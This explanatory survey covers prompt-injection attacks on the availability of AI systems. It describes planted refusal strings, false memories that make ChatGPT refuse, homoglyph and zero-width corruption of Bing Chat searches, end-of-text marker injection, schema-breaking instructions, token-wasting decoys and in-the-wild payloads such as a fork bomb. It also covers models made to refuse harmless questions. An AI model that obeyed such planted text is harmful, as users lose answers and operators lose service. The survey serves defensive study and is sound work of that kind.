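The cause was a faulty filter, not an attack, but anyone could have put one of those names on a web page. If the filter checked the model's input, the chat would have ended when ChatGPT opened the page. If it checked only the reply, the chat would have ended only if the model repeated the name, as it might in a summary. The filter seems to have checked the reply, because the Journal reported that ChatGPT deleted an answer it had partly written.

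Anthropic also runs filters outside its models. Its *Handle streaming refusals* explains that on Claude 4 and later, classifiers check a reply as the developer's application receives it and can stop it with a refusal code. Anthropic documented a fixed string that triggers this code so developers can test how their software handles it.

Nick Frichette pointed out on Hacking the Cloud that an attacker could plant the string in any text that reaches the model. Because each request includes the conversation so far, the string would keep causing refusals until someone removed it. He also reports that it has turned up in malware, presumably to stop Claude from analysing the code. zabuqasem says in *Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String* that Anthropic has since patched this behaviour. Frichette's page is now a historical record.

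Even with the patch, other text that the classifiers treat as a violation could have the same effect. Anthropic still tells developers to reset the conversation after a refusal, since further requests will otherwise fail. A reset restores service but loses the earlier work. If a web page or tool result caused the refusal, the application could delete only that text and try again.

### Refusals that carry over to later chats

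Opening a new chat doesn't help if the assistant has saved the attacker's instruction in its long-term memory. OpenAI gave ChatGPT such a memory in May 2024. The application stores facts about the user and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. Rehberger found that injected text in a website, document or image could make ChatGPT save a false memory. In one demonstration, the memory made ChatGPT refuse to answer any further.

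Rehberger doesn't report how often the refusal attack worked. OpenAI chose to let ChatGPT save memories without asking the user to confirm, and he reports no later change that addresses the attack. Deleting the memory should end the refusals, but the user first has to suspect that a memory is the cause. Someone who read the malicious page weeks earlier might reasonably assume that the service was broken.

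A poisoned memory can affect every question a single user asks, whereas a blocker document affects only certain questions, but for everyone who uses the document store. In Rehberger's other, much more limited example, an email with hidden instructions made Microsoft's Copilot refuse to summarise it.

### Refusing readily or staying available

There are good reasons for an assistant to refuse readily. A user can ask again after a mistaken refusal, but a company can't take back dangerous instructions once the assistant has given them. People who want forbidden material may also hide requests in documents, and a filter that ignored documents would miss them. A filter outside the model also keeps working when injected text has misled the model.

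The argument for making assistants refuse less readily is that attackers can choose which harmless questions get refused. A filter might wrongly block only one harmless question in 1,000 on ordinary text. With a planted document, an attacker might still make it block most attempts to ask one particular question, such as whether a company has had safety complaints. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows how attackers can exploit false alarms in safety filters and calls for developers to test for them. Shafran and colleagues want resistance to blocking to count as a safety property in its own right. They found that Llama-2-7B, the most trustworthy of three small models on one safety benchmark, was also the easiest to block. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and comparisons with other benchmarks gave mixed results.

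Maskey and colleagues tried to reduce mistaken refusals by shifting the model's internal state towards states associated with safe, helpful answers. They report that the model refused fewer harmless questions and still refused harmful ones. Chaudhari and colleagues discuss, but did not test, having the model answer from each retrieved document separately and then combining the answers. One poisoned document among five would then spoil only one of the five answers. This requires more model calls and would work badly for questions whose answer depends on several documents.

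Anthropic's documentation also suggests retrying a refused request on a different model. Its *Handling stop reasons* page advised developers who saw frequent refusals on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 to try Sonnet 4, which has different usage restrictions. This keeps the service running, but if the second model has weaker safeguards, an attacker could trigger a refusal to have the request sent to that model.

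When a question is harmless, it is often best for the assistant to ignore a suspicious document and answer from the others. But a real court order protecting someone's identity could look just like the fake one in TabooRAG, and an assistant that ignored the real order might reveal the person's name.

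## How can injected formatting break the systems that read a model's output?

Software processes much of a language model's output before any person sees it. A search engine receives the model's query, a database receives the values the model copied from a form, and an agent's software runs the model's tool calls. A program that expects a number may stop with an error if it receives "about 120 euros", even though a person would understand the price. Injected text can therefore break a service by changing the format of the model's output, even if the answer is correct.

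NIST (2025) treats this as a general weakness of applications built on generative models. Some of these applications put the model's output straight into a web page or a command that runs without human supervision, so output that the developer didn't plan for can disrupt the steps that follow.

A program that can't read the model's output usually reports an error, so the operator can see that something is wrong. But a search engine that receives a garbled query still runs the search and returns whatever it finds, and the log shows a successful call.

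### Search queries in look-alike letters

In one Bing Chat experiment in *Not what you've signed up for*, the open page contained hidden instructions for the chatbot to corrupt each search query before using it. Obvious nonsense in the displayed search terms would have revealed the attack, so the researchers had the model replace each character with a homoglyph, a look-alike character with a different code.

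The model worked out sensible search terms from the user's question, then rewrote them in look-alike characters. The terms looked normal to the user, but the search engine received different characters and returned useless results, which the model then had to use for its answer.

The Unicode standard assigns each character a number. The Latin letter e is U+0065, and the Cyrillic letter е is U+0435. A program that looks up "hotel" in an index compares these numbers, so a version with a Cyrillic е doesn't match, although most fonts draw the two words identically. Replacing every e in "hotels near Prague Castle" would stop all four words from matching. A search engine that corrects spelling might still recover the query, but this becomes harder as more letters change.

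As a result, Bing Chat sometimes invented an answer, especially in its "Creative" mode. The user saw familiar search terms, a fluent answer and a list of irrelevant sources, and could only discover that the sources didn't support the answer by opening them.

### What character normalisation repairs

Software can convert different versions of a character to a standard one before comparing text. A common method, the Unicode normalisation form NFKC, repairs some altered queries but does not reverse either of the tricks used against Bing Chat.

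| Character in the query | After NFKC | Further repair needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width Latin e (U+FF45), used in East Asian typesetting | Ordinary e (U+0065) | None |
| Mathematical bold e (U+1D41E) | Ordinary e (U+0065) | None |
| Ordinary e followed by a separate acute accent (U+0301) | Single character é (U+00E9) | None |
| Cyrillic е (U+0435) | Unchanged | Check for confusable characters |
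| Zero-width joiner (U+200D), which is invisible | Unchanged | Removal of invisible characters |

NFKC leaves the Cyrillic letter unchanged because Unicode classifies it as a letter of another alphabet, not a variant of the Latin one. This is sensible, because converting Cyrillic letters to Latin ones would corrupt Russian queries.

The Unicode Consortium also publishes a table of confusable characters. Software can use it to convert two strings into simplified forms, called skeletons, and check whether they match. Skeletons are only useful for comparison. The table maps the letter m to the pair rn, because they look alike in many fonts, so "modern" and "modem" both become "rnodern". An application that sent skeletons to a search engine would corrupt some queries itself, as the attacker does.

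A more practical check is to flag any word that mixes alphabets, such as "hotel" spelled with a Cyrillic е. It would miss a word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, such as "соре" for "cope". However, many English words contain a letter with no close Cyrillic look-alike, so an attacker can't disguise a whole query this way without mixing alphabets or making it look odd.

The system has to check the query for altered characters before sending it to the search engine, because those characters first appear when the model writes the query. The attacker can write the injected instruction in ordinary letters, so cleaning the web page beforehand would not prevent the problem.

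### Invisible characters in search results

Another injection let Bing Chat's search run normally but corrupted the results afterwards. It instructed the model to insert a zero-width joiner into every token of the results and then answer from the altered text. A zero-width joiner is an invisible character that makes software join the characters on either side of it, for example to combine several emoji into one picture.

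If the model puts a joiner between each pair of letters, "hotel" grows from 5 characters to 9, and from 5 bytes to 17 in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text. A model that normally reads the word as one token would probably have to read it as several. Writing the results in this form also takes longer, so the attack can delay the answer as well as corrupt it.

The researchers found that the task could lead the chatbot to invent its answer. When a user asked for a summary of an article, the chatbot could guess the subject from words in the article's web address. If the address had no useful words, the chatbot could make up the summary.

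Removing joiners from incoming search results would not prevent this, because the model adds them later. Removing them from the final answer would clean up the text but couldn't correct an invented summary. Removing them from a search query does help, because the original letters are still in place. But systems shouldn't remove joiners from all text, because they hold some emoji together and Sinhala spelling needs them.

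### A reply that ends before it starts

Bing Chat users had noticed that the chatbot couldn't repeat the end-of-text marker, and that it failed to finish a sentence if they asked for the marker in the middle. Researchers turned this into an attack by telling the model to start every sentence with the marker. Bing Chat then often returned its search results as links with no text. The researchers also disguised the marker in another version of the attack to get past filters.

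The end-of-text marker is a control token. A tokeniser, the program that turns text into tokens, gives each control token its own reserved number. In OpenAI's public tokeniser for GPT-4, the end-of-text token is 100257. The reply ends when the model generates this token, so if it comes first, the reply is empty.

The same marker can also appear as ordinary text, because its name consists of letters and punctuation that anyone can type. A tokeniser can split those characters into several ordinary tokens, as it would an unfamiliar word. The model then reads the characters as text rather than as the marker, so they don't trigger a stop.

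Tokenisers differ in how they handle outside text that contains those characters. OpenAI's tiktoken library raises an error by default, unless the developer allows the control token or has the characters treated as ordinary text. Hugging Face's Transformers library converts them into the control token by default, though developers can usually turn this off. The safest approach is to encode all outside text as ordinary text and add the control tokens separately. Raising an error is safe for the model but can create another availability problem. Many applications count a document's tokens before sending it, so a page that merely mentions the marker can crash an application that doesn't handle the error.

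Encoding the input correctly doesn't fully prevent the Bing Chat attack, because the injected text is an instruction to write the marker. A model might respond by generating the reserved number, or it might write the characters as ordinary text, which would still cut off the reply if other software searches the output for them. Many model interfaces let developers choose strings that end the output wherever they appear, called stop sequences. An attacker who guesses the stop sequence could try to make the model begin its reply with it. The researchers couldn't see inside Bing Chat, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model generated the reserved number or ordinary text.

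The application can easily check for an empty reply, but a retry with the same page may produce another one.

Text that only resembles a control token can also affect a model. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tested injected text with fake role markers, which imitate the start of a new speaker's turn. Handlebars is a template tool that inserts text into a prompt and can escape characters such as angle brackets, replacing them with harmless codes. The researchers counted how often a model abandoned its task and wrote the attacker's chosen word.

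| Model | Success with raw markers | Success with escaped markers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Escaping reduced the success rate by at most 14 percentage points, so most of the effect came from the instruction rather than the exact characters around it. Success rates differed much more between models than they did with and without escaping.

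### Requests to encode, reverse or translate the answer

An attacker can also ask for a complete answer in a form that the user or the next program can't read. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) includes such requests in BIPIA, an early benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Of the 15 types of attack on text tasks in the test set, five are requests to write the answer in a substitution cipher, in a base encoding (which represents data in a limited set of characters), backwards, with emoji in place of words, or in a rare language.

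The researchers put each instruction at the beginning, middle or end of an email, news page, table or article, and asked 25 models to answer a question or write a summary. They used fixed rules, another language model or a language detector to decide whether the attack succeeded. The table gives results for five models and the average for all 25.

| Model | Email questions | Web questions | Summaries | All tasks, including code |
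|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.6% | 12.1% | 20.5% | 17.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.3% | 10.3% | 21.1% | 16.9% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 12.9% | 14.9% | 22.4% | 18.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 10.4% | 10.3% | 16.5% | 12.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.5% | 5.8% | 16.3% | 9.7% |
| Average of 25 models | 7.3% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 11.8% |

These rates combine formatting requests with other attacks, such as advertising, scams and unrelated tasks, and the last column also includes malicious code. Yi and colleagues tabulated success by application and showed attack categories only in charts. They report that formatting requests succeeded more often than unrelated tasks, especially on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. One explanation they offer is that a formatting request need not conflict with the user's task. A model can summarise an article and then reverse the summary, but if it follows an instruction to do something else instead,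 it doesn't summarise the article.

Summaries were probably more vulnerable because the article came last in the prompt, so an instruction at the end of the article was the last thing the model read. In the other text tasks, the user's question came after the outside text.

The results are historical, and BIPIA did not pass the altered answers to another program. A patient person can read a reversed sentence or decode a simple cipher, so a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't always mean that the user lost the answer. A program that expects English text or a date would be more likely to fail on such output.

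Yi and colleagues also tested a defence that marks the start and end of outside text with two reserved control tokens and trains models to ignore instructions between them. With the best training data, the overall attack success rate fell from 10.5% to 1.3% on Vicuna-7B and from 12.9% to 0.3% on Vicuna-13B. The defence relies on the tokeniser treating any markers typed in outside text as ordinary text. Otherwise, an attacker could type the closing marker, and the model might treat the rest of the page as coming from the application.

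### Output that a parser can't read

Programs often ask a model for JSON, a text format that puts named fields and their values inside braces. A parser turns this text into data, and a schema lists the fields the data must have and the type of value each may hold. An extra comma can make the JSON unreadable to the parser, and a renamed field can make the next program fail even if the parser accepts the text.

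In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested whether injected text could make models violate a schema. They used six industrial tasks, such as turning a supplier's safety sheet into a hazard summary or a technician's notes into a work order. They either hid the text in the source document, as in indirect injection, or added it to the end of the prompt.

The instruction to break the schema succeeded in 61% of trials when it was in the document and 71% when it was in the prompt, for an overall average of 66%. The rate varied widely between models. It was 46% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet (which the paper calls version 4.6 in one place and 5 in another), so the three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, must have averaged about 94%. BIPIA found in 2023 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, but in this test the large commercial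 models were much harder to attack than the small ones.

The same test covered instructions to falsify a value, which worked better on the commercial models. They succeeded in every trial on GPT-4o and in 45% on Claude Sonnet. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false value looks like an ordinary correction, whereas an order to ignore the schema openly contradicts the task. A false value is an integrity failure, but it can also stop a service. If a later program divides a total by the number of items and the model reports zero items, the program may crash.

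The experiment didn't run the programs that would normally read these documents. A script searched each output for signs that the model had followed the injected instruction, so the results measure how often models followed it, not how often a factory's software stopped. Injected instructions to break the schema worked more often than a plain order to override the instructions, which succeeded in 36–58% of trials depending on the task. Watson and colleagues' claim that the schema's rule against extra fields made the attack less effective therefore seems doubtful. They passed the schema to the model along with the prompt, so the model could still break the rule. A program that enforced the rule would have rejected any output with an extra field.

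The damage from one unreadable output depends on how much work the application puts into each call. If an application asks for a single JSON list covering 200 customer reviews, one hostile review could make the whole list unreadable. With one call per review, the application would lose only the output for that review, though 200 calls cost more because each repeats the instructions.

Tests of this kind are still rare. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 56 attacks on agents that use a command line. Its five categories cover stolen data, altered data, extra privileges, disabled safeguards and poisoned software packages, but not malformed output. This makes the results of *When the Spec Sheet Lies* useful, but the evidence is narrow because the tests used five synthetic documents per task and only two families of large commercial models.

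### When the model misreads structured data

Structured formats can also make injections in a model's input less effective. *ToolHazard* (2026) compared tool results in free text with results in the structured formats JSON and YAML, and found that injected text succeeded substantially more often in free text. The researchers suspect that field names and punctuation partly separate the data from the instructions.

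The separation is only partial because a model infers from patterns where a JSON value ends, whereas a parser applies fixed rules, such as treating a quotation mark after an escape character as part of the value. An attacker can exploit this by writing a comment that looks like the end of one record and the beginning of another. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this with calendar events, emails, code comments and other data, using questions such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. The attack succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of JSON tests, depending on the model, and in 33.3–100% of tests with the structure of a web page.

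Most of these errors affect integrity, since the user gets a wrong author or count. But an agent that misreads the number of records might call a tool for a record that doesn't exist. Validating the JSON first wouldn't catch the problem, because the attacker's comment is valid text inside its field. One defence in the paper adds a random code to the real field names and tells the model to trust only names with that code.

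A careless defence can itself break the format. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses a model to remove injected instructions from data before the main model reads it. Filtering a whole JSON string sometimes produced invalid JSON, so the researchers parsed the data first, filtered each field name and value separately, and then rebuilt the structure.

### Forcing the output to fit a schema

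A developer can enforce a schema while the model is writing, a method called schema-constrained decoding. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software works out which tokens could come next in valid output and removes all the others. The new probability of a token *t* is

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) × *m*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*) × *m*(*u*)

where *m* is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, and the sum runs over every token *u*. Suppose injected text makes the model 90% likely to begin with an apology and only 10% likely to begin with the opening brace. If the schema requires the brace and no other token is allowed, the brace's probability becomes 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. The model has to write it, however persuasive the injected text is.

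The end-of-text token is also forbidden until the output is complete, which stops an attacker from making the model end its reply at the first token. However, the schema may allow an empty string as a value, so the attacker could still make the model return valid JSON that contains nothing.

| Change caused by injected text | Effect without a constraint | Can it still happen with schema-constrained decoding? |
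|---|---|---|
| A sentence before the JSON | The parser rejects the output | No |
| A renamed required field | The next program can't find the value | No |
| Text in a number field | The next program may stop with an error | No |
| Look-alike letters in a search query | The search finds little or nothing | Yes, if the field accepts any text |
| A false number | The next program uses it | Yes |
| An answer too long for the token cap | The parser rejects the unfinished output | Yes |

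A tighter schema can remove some of the remaining possibilities. If a field may hold only one of five city codes, the model can't write a code in look-alike letters. A search query field has to accept almost any text, so it still needs the character checks.

The constraint in the last row of the table only guarantees the structure of output that the model finishes. Suppose an application allows 4,000 output tokens and asks for a JSON object with a summary field. If injected text asks for a 5,000-token summary, the software will stop the model in the middle of the field, before the closing quotation mark and brace. Every token was valid when the model wrote it, but the parser can't read the result. A limit on the field's length would prevent this if the decoding software enforces it.

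*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) shows how often truncation can happen without injected text. In one experiment, a Gemini model was instructed to mislead other models in debates about difficult mathematics problems, and a program looked for its final answer in a box. The program found no boxed answer in 189 of 786 replies (24%), all of which had reached the token limit. About half of those replies had stated the answer in the text but never put it in the box. Of the 66 problems that caused a failure, 61 did so in all three runs, so trying again would rarely have helped.

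Output can also fit its schema and still disable the service. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested injected text in the security logs that a model reads to help analysts respond to attacks. Across all the tests, injections succeeded 26.6% of the time with a basic prompt and 11.8% when the researchers constrained the output, the lowest average success rate of the defences they compared. When the task was to recommend a response, a successful injection made the model recommend no action on a confirmed attack. A schema has to allow that recommendation because it is correct when there is no attack.

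Software therefore has to check the values as well. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) has a model extract only the data it needs from a tool result, then enforces rules about the format and logic of that data. For instance, a travel application could reject a hotel booking whose departure date comes before its arrival date. Such a rule wouldn't detect a false but plausible price, so the application would have to look the price up again in the hotel's own system.

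## Do these attacks work on current systems, and has anyone used them?

Researchers have slowed down or blocked several models released in 2026, and people have put disruptive instructions on live web pages. But there is little sign that anyone has used injected text to cause serious disruption. Two security companies that study attacks on AI budgets still had no confirmed case to report, Bitsight in July 2026 and Forcepoint in September 2026.

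Laboratory results vary a lot with the kind of attack. Decoy puzzles slowed Claude Fable 5 and false risks made GPT-5.2 refuse, but the Claude models tested almost always ignored fake role markers and orders to break a schema. The successful attacks used text that looked relevant or gave the model a reason to do the extra work, while the failed ones used a plain order to do something else.

Test systems also tend to have fewer safeguards than commercial products. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, tested a summariser with no protection against injections. A commercial email assistant may filter a message before the model reads it, so the same hidden text might fail there. However, Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem a company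 can solve once and stop working on.

### What resistance figures count

Developers publish figures on how well their models resist injections, but the attacks tested usually try to make the model do something harmful, so the figures don't show how often injected text makes a model slow or leaves the user without an answer. In Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a single strong injection succeeded about 5% of the time on Opus 4.5, and about one time in eight on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. With ten attempts, the rates rose to about a third for Opus 4.5 and about 60% for the other two. The attacks came from the security company Gray Swan, whose benchmark covers breaches of confidentiality, conflicting objectives, and forbidden content and actions. All three developers have released newer models since.

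AgentDojo, a widely used 2024 benchmark, comes closer to measuring availability. It gives an agent tasks in simulated email, chat, banking and travel software, and plants instructions in the data that the tools return. An attack succeeds if the agent achieves the attacker's goal by the end of the run, for example by sending money to the wrong account. AgentDojo also reports utility under attack, which is the share of attacked tasks where the agent still does what the user asked without harmful side effects. If this share falls well below the agent's normal completion rate, the attack has harmed the user even when the attacker's goal failed.

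AgentDojo's code also includes several denial-of-service attacks. They plant text that tells the agent to stop, or that contains abuse or a request for help with a crime, to try to make the model refuse to continue. AgentDojo counts such an attack as successful whenever the agent fails the user's task, even if it would have failed without the attack. In *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B completed only 13 to 15 of 56 AgentDojo tasks with no attack, so planted text that had no effect would still score at least 73% on that model. The rule also counts an agent as unaffected if it does an hour of pointless work before finishing the task.

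Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, tested a defence that changes the model's internal state as it reads tool results. The method compares cases where the model followed an embedded instruction with cases where it didn't, and finds a direction that separates them. It then subtracts that direction from every token of every tool result, so it doesn't have to detect which tokens are hostile. On five open-weight models (models anyone can download), AgentDojo attacks succeeded in 10–49% of cases without the defence and 0.6–7.9% with it. When an attacker adapted the wording, attacks succeeded in 18–19% of cases on the two models Russinovich tested most thoroughly, compared with 67–73% without the defence.

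The paper ranks the attacker's goals by severity. The most serious is making the agent call a tool of the attacker's choice with the attacker's content. The next is putting the attacker's content into an argument of a legitimate call. Russinovich counts both as a compromise. He also tracks injected text that leaks into other calls, but doesn't count that as a compromise.

This ranking does not include slow answers, refusals or missing calls. It could still include one availability attack, rewriting a search query in look-alike letters, because the result is a legitimate call with an argument that the attacker has changed. The defence resisted changed arguments in 13 of 18 tests. It might also do little against a long list of related topics, which contains no instruction to suppress, but the experiments don't cover that case.

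Russinovich does guard against one kind of lost availability. He rejects any defence that stops attacks by making the agent refuse to act, and checks that the defended agent doesn't fail to act more often than it did before. On the more capable models, every other defence with a lower compromise rate either retrained the model or lost 22–89% of its usefulness on ordinary requests, so a developer who looked only at the attack success rate would have chosen one of those.

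If an agent stops work whenever a detector finds an injection, and the detector catches every injection, no theft succeeds and the published attack success rate is 0%. But anyone can then stop the agent by planting an obvious injection, and a better detector makes this more reliable. A test of availability has to compare completed tasks, tokens used and waiting time with and without the injected text.

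### Disruptive text on the public web

Three security teams have searched live web pages for injected text. Google used Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages each. Software searched for phrases typical of injected prompts, and most of the raw matches were articles about prompt injection. Google's Gemini model then judged whether each passage was out of place, and people reviewed the results. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, analysed detections from its own monitoring. Forcepoint did the same in Mayur Sewani's report *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*.

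| Survey | Disruptive cases described | What the text tried to do |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No count given | Send AI agents to a page that never finishes loading |
| Unit 42 | 3 of 12 | Crash the agent's computer; make the agent write nonsense; make it repeat one word millions of times |
| Sewani | 2 of 10 | Make the assistant refuse because of a supposed copyright ban; make it give a stock refusal |

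The counts can't be added together, because at least one page, an attempt to obtain a $5,000 payment, appears in both the Unit 42 and Forcepoint reports. They also depend on the definition of disruption. For example, another page in Sewani's list is meant to make assistants insert one irrelevant word repeatedly into their summaries. Sewani classifies this as output hijacking, though it would also spoil the user's summary.

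Unit 42 also classified all its detections by intent. Irrelevant output was the largest group, at 28.6%, and attempts to make an assistant refuse to process a page were another 8.1%. More than a third of the detected injections were therefore aimed at disruption, although many would do very little harm. For example, a recipe added to an otherwise good summary would waste only a few seconds of the user's time.

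The three Unit 42 cases differ greatly in how much damage they could do. Repeating a word millions of times would take hours, but an ordinary cap on output tokens would end the reply early. The crash attempt is a prompt to run a command that keeps copying itself until the computer has no capacity left, and another that deletes the computer's files. It could cause permanent damage, but only if the agent follows the web page's instructions and can run commands on a machine that matters.

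One of Sewani's two cases contains what looks like the string Anthropic published for developers to test refusals. Sewani treats it as an imitation of a secret internal token and doesn't mention the published string, which the site's owner may have copied. The label on the hidden text suggests a joke, but Sewani reads the label as camouflage.

He also thinks that similar wording on several sites points to organised tools. Google found mostly individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and little sign of the more advanced methods in published research. Google's reading seems more plausible for the disruptive cases, since the similar wording could also come from people copying each other's jokes. Attackers who want money have also been active, but with goals other than disruption. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*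 describes two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler, a payment scam and an impersonation of a cryptocurrency service.

Google repeated its scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. But it counted theft and destruction as malicious and listed the endless page separately, as a way of deterring AI agents, so the increase doesn't show that attempts to waste resources are growing.

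These findings show what people have tried, but not how often it worked. Unit 42 rates each injection by its apparent purpose because defenders can seldom see which ones work. The searches were also more likely to find crude attacks, because Google and Forcepoint looked for phrases such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, which a decoy puzzle or a false compliance notice doesn't need. Google's archive leaves out most social media, and none of the three teams searched private inboxes or company document stores, where a false notice might do more damage than on a public page.

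### Why confirmed cases are missing

Emma Stevens, a researcher at Bitsight, calls attacks that make a company's AI system waste tokens "token torching". In *Token Torching*, she describes hidden puzzles, contradictory facts and prompts that provoke very long replies. She told IT Brew, in *Meet the newest AI security threat*, that she had found 275 results on the deep and dark web in which people claimed to have carried out such attacks or discussed how to do so. None included proof, and Bitsight had not seen a confirmed attack.

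Victims might not recognise an attack. Stevens says the requests can look normal and the system can work as designed, so the first sign may be a high bill or an exhausted quota. Forcepoint's Jyotika Singh, quoted by SC Media, says security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely look at prompts. So a company could pay for an attack without anyone connecting the cost to the web page that caused it.

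The lack of reports still tells us something about scale. If victims recognise and report a fraction *r* of attacks, the chance of hearing about none of them after *n* attacks is

*P*(no reports) = (1 − *r*)^*n*

If *r* is 1%, there is a 61% chance of no reports after 50 attacks, but less than a 1% chance after 500. Occasional attacks could therefore easily have gone unnoticed, but widespread ones would probably have produced at least one confirmed case, unless victims recognise far fewer than one in a hundred.

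The known cases of criminals running up large AI bills involve stolen accounts and keys. Unit 42 has responded to a growing number of thefts of developers' keys for paid AI services. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* lists three recent losses, of nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000. A thief can use or resell the computing power, whereas someone who plants a puzzle in a web page gains nothing from the tokens an AI wastes on it.

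It would also take many successful injections to match the $25,000 loss. If output tokens cost $10 per million, a decoy that adds 7,000 tokens costs the operator 7 cents, so it would have to affect about 357,000 requests. An attacker who controlled a tool and added 65,000 tokens to each run would need about 38,000 runs. Injected text is therefore a poor way to run up a bill if that is the attacker's only goal, unless the agent has access to expensive tools.

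### Injected text as a defence

Some people who plant disruptive text are protecting their own sites. Google found a site where hidden text directs AI readers to a separate page that sends text endlessly. The model only has to open the link, and the software that downloads pages is then left waiting. Google thinks the site's owner may hope to waste the visitor's resources or cause a timeout. A download limit would prevent most of the damage, even if the model kept following the link.

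Site owners can have good reasons to discourage crawlers, which use their bandwidth and copy their work. But the same hidden text may also trap an assistant that is fetching one article for a reader. Unit 42 rates ordinary attempts to keep bots away as low severity, but rates making an assistant refuse a page as medium. The fork bomb, a command that copies itself, also appears on a page that objects to scraping. Destroying a visitor's files goes far beyond protecting a site.

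Text addressed to AI agents can also be helpful. At the start of its article, Unit 42 asks them to treat its examples as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. A filter that rejected every page addressing an AI would reject this warning too.

The surveys don't measure how well such text keeps crawlers away, but *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tests a similar defence against automated hackers. The defence, called Mantis, sets up fake services that look vulnerable and hides instructions in their replies. An attacking agent that reads them may start exploring an endless fake file system, which wastes its operator's time and money. In a more aggressive version, the instructions lead the agent to give the defender access to its operator's computer. The researchers report that Mantis was more than 95% effective in their experiments.

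The attacking agent is easier to target because it has to read what the services return in order to attack them, and the defender controls every reply, much as a hostile tool server does. The experiments used models from 2024, so agents running current models might resist better. Trapping an intruder in a fake file system is easier to justify than breaking into the intruder's computer, which may be illegal and could harm a third party whose machine the intruder has taken over.

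### How serious is the harm?

Unit 42 puts irrelevant output and minor resource exhaustion in its lowest severity class because they cause no lasting harm. This seems right for a person using a chatbot. The user can close the page and ask again, and limits on output and time usually stop the attack before it uses many resources. No data has leaked, and normal service returns once the injected text is out of the context.

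Stevens gives several reasons to take the harm more seriously. An attack that uses up a company's quota can lock out its staff until the quota renews, and a company that can't control its costs may turn off the AI feature altogether. She also suggests that attackers could drain a company's tokens to distract its security team while they steal credentials. These scenarios are plausible, but Bitsight has no confirmed example of any of them, and it sells services that it recommends as protection against the threat.

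The harm also lasts longer when nobody is watching, for example when a false warning stops an agent running overnight. If the agent was responding to a security alert, the delay may do far more harm than the wasted tokens.

OWASP's 2026 list seems to support the more serious view, since it moved unbounded consumption (failing to limit the resources an application uses) from tenth place to sixth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP now defines this risk mainly by cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger expensive computation. Reasoning models and connected tools have increased that asymmetry.

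But the category is much broader than injected text. The examples in OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* include oversized inputs and floods of requests that an attacker sends directly. The 2026 version also covers stolen keys and attempts to copy a model by querying it many times. The losses that Okta lists could justify a higher rank even if no web page had caused a model to waste tokens.

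The ranking also partly reflects opinion, because a vote by practitioners counts for three quarters of the score and incident data for one quarter. OWASP (2026) describes the data as thousands of real-world security incidents. Invicti says there were 7,714 incidents, taken from public vulnerability databases, and that 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Such databases mostly record software flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them.

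The vote kept prompt injection in first place, although the incident data alone would have put it outside the top ten. OWASP attributes the low incident count to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer of them reach the databases. That may be true, but the count could also be low because few attackers have tried, or because an attack on one company's assistant rarely leads to an entry in a vulnerability database.

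By contrast, OWASP lowered another relevant category, improper output handling, from fifth place to tenth. This category covers applications that pass a model's output to other software without proper checks. Invicti attributes the drop to other risks having become more urgent, and notes that the category now covers more kinds of output.

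## What limits the damage?

An operator can try to stop injected text from influencing the model, or can accept that some of it will get through and limit its effects. Most research has gone into the first approach. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 defences published up to October 2025. All 41 protected integrity and 17 also protected confidentiality, but none protected availability. Only 2 of the 37 attack papers in the review studied attacks meant to cause disruption.

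### Stopping the model from obeying outside text

Training teaches the model to give tool results less authority, using examples in which their instructions differ from those of the system prompt or the user. An application can also put delimiters around tool results and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside.

An availability attack can avoid the conflict that this training relies on, because checking one more source or solving a puzzle before answering doesn't contradict the user's request. Shafran and colleagues' small test of StruQ and SecAlign is one of the few tests of trained defences against an availability goal.

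Another method removes instructions from tool results before the agent reads them. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* adds a second step for long text, such as an email that the user wants summarised, where almost any sentence might be needed. The software shows the text to a model separately and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model doesn't, the software treats the text as safe. A decoy puzzle or an order not to search wouldn't normally trigger a tool call, so this step would probably let both through.

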